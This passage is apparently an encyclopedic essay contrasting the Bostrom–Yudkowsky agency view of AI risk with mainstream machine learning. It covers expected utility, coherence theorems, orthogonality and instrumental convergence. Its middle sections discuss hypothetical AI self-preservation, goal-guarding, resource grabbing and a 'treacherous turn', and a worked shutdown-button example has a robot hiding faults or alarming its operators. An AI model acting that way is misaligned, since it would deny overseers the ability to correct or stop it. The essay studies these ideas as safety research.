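# The Bostrom–Yudkowsky Agency View of AI Risk and Mainstream Machine Learning: Why They Speak Different Theoretical Languages

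## The two communities and the basic terms

The agency view of AI risk treats an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a goal-directed decision-maker, however it was built. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher. Mainstream machine learning is the academic and industrial field that builds AI systems by fitting them to data or reward and judges them by measured performance. Since about 2000, the two groups have described the same technology in vocabularies with little in common. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about rational agents, goals and utility functions, while machine learning researchers wrote about data, loss functions, policies and test results.

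### Two institutes and a blog, 2000 to 2014

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, its original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, treats the 2000s as the point where speculation about thinking machines gave way to more formal reasoning. This reasoning drew on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and Bayesian probability, which gives rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in.

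Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. Its members came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years (*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). AI was not yet the main focus. The first large project, funded by the European Union, concerned the ethics of human enhancement.

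In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its principal writers. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* records that Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community blog that opened in February 2009. The posts covered human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Much of Yudkowsky's contribution to the agency view therefore appeared in blog posts, whereas Bostrom also published in philosophy journals.

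In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became his best-known contribution, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a bestseller that brought the case for AI risk to a general audience. By then FHI had hired two technical researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, to work on AI.

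The Singularity Institute became MIRI in January 2013. The immediate reason was that it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and had agreed to end the confusion between the two names. MIRI (2013) also reported that researchers, when asked about possible names, said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The bland new name suited a move towards technical research, and for the next five years the institute concentrated on foundational mathematical problems.

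### The machine learning conferences

Machine learning has no founding institute of this kind. Its researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, traces NeurIPS to a 1982 workshop at the California Institute of Technology, where 75 people met to discuss John Hopfield's model of a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The organiser, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, recalls that nobody at the time would admit to working in AI, because it "had promised much and delivered little". About 600 scientists attended the first full conference, in Denver in 1987, including biologists, mathematicians and engineers as well as computer scientists. More than 16,000 people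 attended the 2024 meeting in Vancouver.

The field changed in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, beat every other image-recognition program by a wide margin. Neural networks were decades old, but faster hardware now let researchers build them with many layers, hence the name "deep learning", and train them on far more examples. Burden lists what followed: strong play on Atari video games, the defeat of a champion at the board game Go, and later language models that could handle many tasks without separate training for each. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Bostrom had begun the work behind it in 2009, three years before AlexNet.

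### Agents, losses and rewards

An *agent*, in the broadest sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A delivery robot that reads a map and picks a street is an agent, and a thermostat just barely counts as one. Writers in the agency tradition usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a system that chooses actions for the results it expects from them.

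A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers. Suppose the delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 7 to a parcel that arrives an hour late and 0 to a parcel that never arrives. *Expected utility* is the average of such numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

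EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action. Say that a short route through a tunnel offers a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of getting stuck for good. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A long route makes the parcel an hour late for certain, which is worth 7, so a robot that maximises expected utility goes the long way round. Lower the value of a late parcel from 7 to 5, and the same robot with the same beliefs about the tunnel takes the short route. The definition does not require a list of these numbers anywhere in the robot's software. If its choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them with a utility function that no engineer ever wrote down.

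Machine learning starts from a model, which is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A very simple model might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by a single parameter, *w*. The *loss function* measures how wrong the model is, often as the square of the error. If *w* is $2,000 per square metre, the model predicts a price of $200,000 for a house of 100 square metres. If the house sold for $300,000, the error is 100 in thousands of dollars, and the loss, using squared error, is 10,000.

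*Training* means repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. Raising *w* to $2,500 moves the prediction to $250,000 and cuts the loss to 2,500. A training program makes many small adjustments like this, using records of many sold houses, until the average loss stops falling. Training a large language model is the same kind of process, with billions of parameters and a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text.

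*Generalisation* is success on cases outside the training data. A program that stored the price of every house in its records would have zero loss on those houses but would be useless for predicting the price of any other house. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and report the error on these as "test performance" in their papers.

*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each case. The system tries different actions and receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A robot vacuum cleaner might get +1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and −5 for each collision with the furniture. Training shapes a *policy*, the rule that maps situations to actions. The vacuum cleaner's policy might be to drive forward if there is dirt ahead and turn left if there is a chair leg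 ahead. Engineers usually look for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Training on a reward or loss looks a good deal like maximising expected utility. Burden makes the comparison, and allows that most present-day AI systems maximise expected utility "in some sense", since training raises expected reward or lowers expected loss. The qualification matters because engineers apply the loss or reward during training, and a vacuum cleaner in a customer's living room can run its finished policy without receiving any reward. A utility function describes which outcomes an agent favours when it acts. The definitions leave open whether training on a reward produces a system that favours the outcomes its designers rewarded.

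### "Friendly AI", "AI alignment" and "AI safety"

The people who worried about advanced AI changed the name of their subject more than once. Yudkowsky's early term, "Friendly AI", was in use by 3 May 2001, when the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). Six weeks later, the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term for actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to be "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". The definition concerned outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that it implied no particular internal design. It did, however, assume a machine that plans and has goals, so the term was already tied to the idea of an agent.

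The term "alignment" dates from 2014 and named the task of making a very capable AI's goals match what people value. *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, identifies MIRI's 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as the first MIRI paper to use the term. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote of "the value alignment problem".

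It is unclear who coined the term. A participant from MIRI recalled in the same thread that Russell had suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public. Another participant asked Russell about this at an event and reported that he denied coining it. Both accounts could be true, since Russell may have heard the term elsewhere and passed it on.

According to the LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015, but it became popular only in 2018, with a newsletter by the researcher Rohin Shah and the launch of the Alignment Forum website. The term has since widened to cover training a model to follow instructions and norms.

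"AI safety" was the broader label, and for some of its users the breadth was the attraction. A founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, writing in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, dates its adoption to about 2015. The essay presents this as an attempt to make work on human extinction respectable by grouping it with such matters as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's reading of other people's motives, but the best-known document of the period fits it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, appeared in 2016 and concerned harmful behaviour arising from "poor design of real-world AI systems". It listed five problems:

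- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture;
- scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or trying out new actions without doing damage;
- distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use.

A machine learning researcher with no interest in superintelligence could work on any of these.

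The scope of "AI safety" remains in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They also show that, in practice, many people in the field use the term only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Labels have become a poor guide to what people believe. The essay on "alignment" and "safety" describes a researcher who said they did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

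### Mixed membership

Both communities described AI systems as agents, and each had internal disagreements. Researchers in reinforcement learning have always called their systems agents. Burden points out that when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to describe AI as a rational agent maximising expected value, they were following a wider trend in AI research. Eric Drexler, a researcher at FHI, dissented in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that many uses of very capable AI have little need for an agent with goals of its own, and that companies would more likely build collections of specialised services.

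The two groups were also in contact. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the audience. Sandberg records that Russell gave the keynote address at another Oxford meeting in 2013.

Since then a good part of safety research has moved into machine learning itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with lists of keywords and then with a language model, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, a little under 3% of the total. The keyword method cannot measure how many of those researchers think about AI as Bostrom does, since someone who studies robustness to altered images,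 for example, may never have read *Superintelligence*.

The word "agent" has become common at machine learning conferences. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its December meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Of the 48 in Sydney, 12 have "agent" or "agentic" in the title, including one on the safety and security of agents "in the wild" and another on agents that manage other agents. There, an agent is usually a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Organisers can use the word this way without accepting any theory of utility functions.

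The two groups discussed the same technology, used some of the same words and sometimes attended the same talks. Why did they describe advanced AI so differently, and how much of the difference was a disagreement about the machines themselves?

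## The agency view of AI as a goal-directed decision-maker

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted to predict what a machine far more intelligent than people would do, at a time when nobody knew how to build one. A theory about one kind of program might be out of date before such a machine existed, so they looked for claims that would hold for any sufficiently capable system with a goal, using tools from economics, decision theory and logic.

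### Predicting a machine that nobody had built

Intelligent machines are easiest to imagine as people, and Yudkowsky thought this habit had spoiled most earlier writing about them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he traced stories about robots as enemies, allies and comrades to human social instincts. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution and that a designed mind could lack it. He also held that a safety method could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail as the AI improved.

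Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic in 2001. He considered an AI that sets out to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He argued that the example is alarming because everyone who hears it can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood what people use in their own minds to make that judgement, he thought, might need no compromises in its design.

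Yudkowsky (2006) was warier in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published two years after he drafted it. He argued that human beings occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and that one AI could differ from another more than a person differs from a petunia. Knowing that something is "an intelligence" therefore tells us very little about what it will do. Instead of human psychology, Yudkowsky used the idea of an *optimisation process*, a system that hits small targets among a very large number of possibilities. He compared it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport. Natural selection also fits the definition, since it produces complex working organs without thought.

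Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, also did not care how the machine worked, whether by neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and added, "I don't care what the goal is." He thought that, whatever their design, these systems would come under the same pressures once they became powerful enough.

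Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal. If they create it by copying a human brain, it may keep the human's motives. Someone who knows neither its design nor its goal can still work out which intermediate aims would help with almost any goal. Bostrom expected this last method to work best for the most intelligent agents, since they would be the most likely to notice what would help them.

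### Why Yudkowsky distrusted neural networks

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounted being asked whether he used neural networks in his work on AI. "I think emphatically not," he answered. The other person protested that neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky described the exchange as "a clash of cultures" between people who wanted to understand intelligence and people who hoped to build it without understanding it. He granted that one could in principle build AI blindly, for example by simulating evolution on an enormous computer, but objected that the builders would then have no grounds for expecting a good result.

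In 2008, four years before AlexNet, one reader replied under the post that AI research had already outgrown most of this. The reader recommended recent papers from the conference now called NeurIPS and described the word "neural" in its name as a fossil. Yudkowsky agreed that statistical learning had moved far ahead and said he liked it. He thought the people who still believed in mysterious algorithms were mostly at the start-ups and projects that aimed directly at human-level AI.

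In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted an AI that could rewrite its own code many times and still pursue exactly the same target. He thought this might be possible because engineers already used machine-checked proofs to verify computer chips with 155 million transistors, and a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Neural networks offered nothing comparable, because users could not tell how the networks reached their decisions, and the people who had refined them over the decades had not had this requirement in mind.

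Yudkowsky also worried about what a network learns from examples. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that a network trained on photographs of smiles might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work, but an AI with advanced manufacturing technology could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces instead.

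Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a well-known story that he noted may never have happened. The US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but it is useless in the field. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days, and the network has learned to recognise cloudy weather. The 100 test photographs had the same flaw, so they could not reveal it. A machine learning researcher would call this distribution shift, so here the two sides use different terms for the same failure.

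Hibbard answered indignantly that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that a tiny picture would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky thought that sharper perception would not help. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and even more rules for sorting them into smiles and everything else. A great many of those rules agree on every photograph in the training set. The right rule depends on what people care about, and the photographs do not contain that information.

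Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, later raised an objection in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He pointed out that machine learning often succeeds at tasks too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and asked why human preferences should be different. This is a good objection to the idea that programmers would have to write out human values by hand. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's other point, that a machine could know what its programmers meant and still act on the goal they had actually given it.

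Neural networks later became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems, so the understanding that Yudkowsky demanded turned out to be unnecessary for building capable AI. Their success does not show whether that understanding is necessary for building safe AI.

### Money pumps and expected utility

The usual argument for expecting a powerful AI to have a utility function, even if no engineer has written one into it, starts with the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to exchange a painting for one she likes better. She starts with C. A dealer offers her B in exchange for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar. She accepts every offer and ends up with C again, 3 dollars poorer, and the dealer can start over. Economists call this a *money pump*. In Omohundro's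 version, which has no dealer, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and energy.

Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whatever the weather, so the buyer always loses 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

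In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved how much follows from consistency. They assumed four conditions:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent;
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
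- independence: its preference between two options stays the same after someone mixes both with the same chance of a third.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its utilities can be worked out from its choices between gambles. For example, suppose a delivery robot's utility is 10 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a lost parcel. If the robot is indifferent between a late parcel for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of loss, then a late parcel has a utility of 7. Doubling all three utilities would describe the robot's choices equally well, because only their relative spacing matters.

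Results of this kind are called *coherence theorems*. Omohundro used them to argue that an AI able to inspect and modify itself would become a rational economic agent with a clearly stated utility function. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that a competitor is currently exploiting, but such an AI could look for all of its weaknesses in advance and fix those whose repair took few enough resources.

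Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro and saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in 2018. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, so saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out nothing and cannot separate a dangerous planner from a twitching robot. Predicting danger requires a further assumption, for instance that the utility function depends on some fairly simple feature of the world.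 Shah denied only that the theorems show AI will be goal-directed, and he thought that people might well build goal-directed AI for other reasons, such as its economic value.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and denied that the theorems establish what their users claim. His main target was completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none when someone adds 10 dollars to Rome. It might trade Rome plus 10 dollars for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome alone, losing 10 dollars. But it can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule never loses out because of its incomplete preferences, yet no utility function describes it. The function would have to assign Oslo the same value as both Rome and Rome plus 10 dollars, which would make the extra money worth nothing.

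Those who replied mostly concede the logic and defend a weaker conclusion. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered Shah that inconsistency still leaves an agent worse off whenever it cares about results, and that this creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. John Wentworth and David Lorell answered Thornley that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better, by its own standards, if it commits in advance to a way of filling them. Both replies assume a system that already cares about outcomes and can reorganise itself to better achieve the ones it wants. The money-pump argument has some force for such systems, but it gives no reason to think that a given training method will produce one.

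### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, whatever that end is. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

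Bostrom had several answers to the common objection that a truly intelligent being would see how pointless it is to count grains of sand. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge would force a sand-counting machine to change its ways. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning ability is what makes a machine powerful. Similarly, if there are moral truths, a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to appreciate them and still be a formidable strategist.

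Bostrom also listed exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself. The thesis concerns what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as physical machines and as theoretical constructions like AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This claim is modest because, as Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* puts it, a statement about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a statement about at least one.

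The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute but predicts little on its own. It rebuts the argument that a superintelligence must be kind because it is intelligent. Bostrom added a claim about likelihood, that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This seemed natural in 2012, since a programmer can define pi in a few lines of code and nobody can define human welfare. The claim is much less obvious for a system that learns from human writing.

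### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro's standard example was a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that unless its designers took special precautions, a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while members of some lecture audiences stood up red in the face to object.

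Bostrom called the general claim *instrumental convergence*: some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, he observed, but most of them do it because the alternative would interfere with everything else they want. He discussed five such aims:

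- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists tomorrow can do more for its goal.
- Keeping its goals. If someone replaced an agent's goal, its future self would stop working for the present one. Bostrom considered this more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and may not care which copy lives on.
- Better thinking. More accurate predictions lead to better plans, unless the improvement costs more than it brings in or the agent can rely on expert advice.
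- Better technology. This lets the agent turn the same materials into more of what it values.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything.

Each has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may find expansion a waste of effort. Bostrom's most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, for which expansion would take little effort.

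A modest goal does not remove the problem. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Each check raises that probability by less than the last, but if the AI values nothing else, even a tiny gain justifies more checking and more equipment to check with. Burden retells a larger version from *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to make a million paperclips has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting them.

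On this view, good behaviour is also weak evidence of good goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation helps it calculate more. If it later expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour will change abruptly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes Omohundro's chess example. A chess program searches through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let it look further ahead on the board, but it still would not consider power switches, which are not chess moves. The objection is correct about even the strongest chess programs. Omohundro, however, was describing a robot that chooses actions in the physical world and can foresee their effects, as well as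 what would happen if someone unplugged it. The disagreement is then about whether people will build systems that plan over the real world. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a version of instrumental convergence for certain idealised decision problems.

### Garfinkel's aeroplane windows

Arguments about AI risk often go further and infer that, because most possible goals would give an agent reasons to grab resources, the AI that people eventually build will probably grab them. Garfinkel doubted that one can forecast a technology by counting its possible designs. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one open, but it doesn't follow that airlines will fly with open windows. Similarly, most possible cars have no steering wheel within the driver's reach, and most possible buildings have holes in the floor.

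Garfinkel applied the same reasoning to people. Nearly all possible preferences about how the matter in a room is arranged would require tearing the furniture apart, because there are far more ways for a chair to be in pieces than to be whole. People do not have such preferences, because evolution did not pick their preferences at random. In his view, the important question is whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless versions, and how strongly.

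Yudkowsky had given a similar warning. He told readers to resist generalising over all possible minds, and described the task as choosing one particular optimisation process whose good effects people could establish in advance. Bostrom's definition also refers to a "wide range" of goals and includes no probability for the AI that somebody will actually build. Garfinkel's criticism succeeds against anyone who treats the share of dangerous designs as a probability of disaster.

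A defender can answer that engineers close aeroplane windows because they can see which ones are open and know why it matters at high altitude. Yudkowsky feared that AI would come from an accumulation of working methods whose inventors did not understand the whole but still felt sure that it would be friendly. If developers cannot tell what goal a system has, they cannot reliably select for a good one. Garfinkel replies that progress will probably be gradual, so less powerful systems would show the same faults on a smaller scale, and people would have time to notice and correct them. At this stage, both sides are making claims about engineering practice rather than the space of possible minds.

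### The shutdown problem

Engineers normally stop a faulty program and fix it. Instrumental convergence implies that a capable agent would have reasons to prevent this. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether one could design an agent without such reasons. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety devices or report that they have broken, and makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too.

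Two obvious solutions failed. The first was to forbid manipulation by adding penalties to the utility function, but the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have an incentive to find a method that the definition of "deception" had missed. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. An agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, as it comes to understand that goal, may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging the population.

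They therefore reduced the problem to a single button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its ordinary goal applies if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a fixed utility *s* for shutting down, so the value of a first action *a* is

EU(*a*) = P(no press | *a*) × V(*a*) + P(press | *a*) × *s*

where V(*a*) is the utility that the agent can expect from its ordinary goal after that action. What should *s* be?

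Suppose a delivery robot's operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button if the robot doesn't try to influence them. A successful delivery is worth 10 in that case. The robot can also hide a fault, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm the operators, which raises it to 90%. Either action takes effort that reduces the value of a successful delivery to 9.

| Value of shutdown (*s*) | Leave the operators alone | Hide the fault | Alarm the operators |
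|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 (too high) | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 (equal) | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the robot hides the fault. If shutdown is worth 20, it alarms its operators, and a more powerful agent might do real damage to make someone press the button. Soares and colleagues proved that whenever such manipulation is available, a low enough *s* rewards preventing a press and a high enough *s* rewards causing one. In the example, the robot leaves its operators alone for any *s* between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation reduces its utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as that reduction approaches zero, the range narrows to 10.

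This suggests making the agent indifferent, by adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always equals what the agent would otherwise have expected. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that wants to keep its switch working but wants neither to prevent nor to cause its use. However, as Burden summarises, an indifferent agent has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Suppose the robot can choose a careful route worth 9 for certain, or a reckless one with equal chances of a success worth 10 and a crash worth 0. The reckless route has an expected value of 5, so the robot would normally choose the careful one. But if the robot can arrange for its operators to press the button whenever it crashes, the only cases without a press are the successes, worth 10, and the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The reckless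 route then has an expected value of 10, so the robot takes it.

Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open". They did not plan to attach literal buttons to real machines and treated the case as a small model of correction in general. They also noted that it is easy to make simple programs shut down on command, but the difficulty arises only for an agent that can think of interfering.

Some philosophers have proposed solutions to this problem. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, recommends a version of the "too high" case, an AI whose final goal is its own shutdown. If it became able to escape human control, it would switch itself off, which would alert its developers to the dangerous ability. Goldstein accepts that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down but considers this danger less serious than Soares and colleagues did. Thornley proved more general versions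 of the shutdown results and then returned to the completeness condition, which he had criticised in the money-pump argument. He proposed that an agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown would have no reason to use resources to bring about either. If so, the gaps in preferences that Omohundro expected a rational machine to remove might be worth building in.

### Agent foundations

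The work on corrigibility belonged to a wider MIRI programme called *agent foundations*, which tried to work out how a machine should reason about a world that it is part of. Yudkowsky compared the task to civil engineering, where nobody can say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry a 30-ton lorry, but an engineer can design a particular bridge that certainly will. MIRI hoped to understand idealised agents well enough that someone could one day design an AI and know in advance that its goals would stay the same.

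MIRI's researchers studied decision theory because ordinary theories of choice give odd results when applied to software. Suppose an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both refuse, each gets 1. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Refusing earns more whatever the copy does, so by the standard reasoning both refuse and get 1 point each. But the copies run the same program and will make the same choice, so a program that cooperates would get 3. People rarely face such puzzles, but a company could run thousands of copies of an AI. The researchers wanted to know which theory a capable system ought to follow, and which it would adopt if it could rewrite itself.

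Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, poses a problem for an AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version also acts on what it can prove, the old version has to establish that those proofs can be trusted. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" about some statement, it can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and the AI cannot fully approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It could approve one with a weaker logic, but after many revisions little of the original logic's strength would remain.

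The researchers also needed a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. A sensible person who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi would give a 10% probability to its being a 7. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner must give this claim a probability of either 0 or 1. Real machines have limited time, so any theory of how they should reason has to allow for facts that they could work out but have not.

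These problems are well defined, and some are difficult. They assume a reasoner already exists and concern how it should make choices, trust itself and revise itself. The proof about the shutdown button has the same form. It uses a set of actions, a set of probabilities and a utility function, but no training data, loss function or parameters.

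## The machine learning view of AI as a system trained on data

Machine learning researchers try to predict outcomes without first having a theory of what causes them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces this approach to 1693, when the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within a year. A government could use his estimates to price life annuities without knowing what the buyers would die of. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand an idealised reasoner before anyone built one, whereas machine learning engineers usually build a system from examples, measure how well it works, and explain it later if they can.

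### Empirical risk minimisation

Most machine learning is some version of a procedure called *empirical risk minimisation*. An engineer collects *n* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a correct answer *y*ᵢ, and picks a family of functions to search. The procedure then chooses the function *f* with the lowest average loss on the examples:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ L(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This average is the *empirical risk*. The engineer wants a low *risk*, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute the risk directly, so the engineer minimises the empirical risk and hopes the risk is low too.

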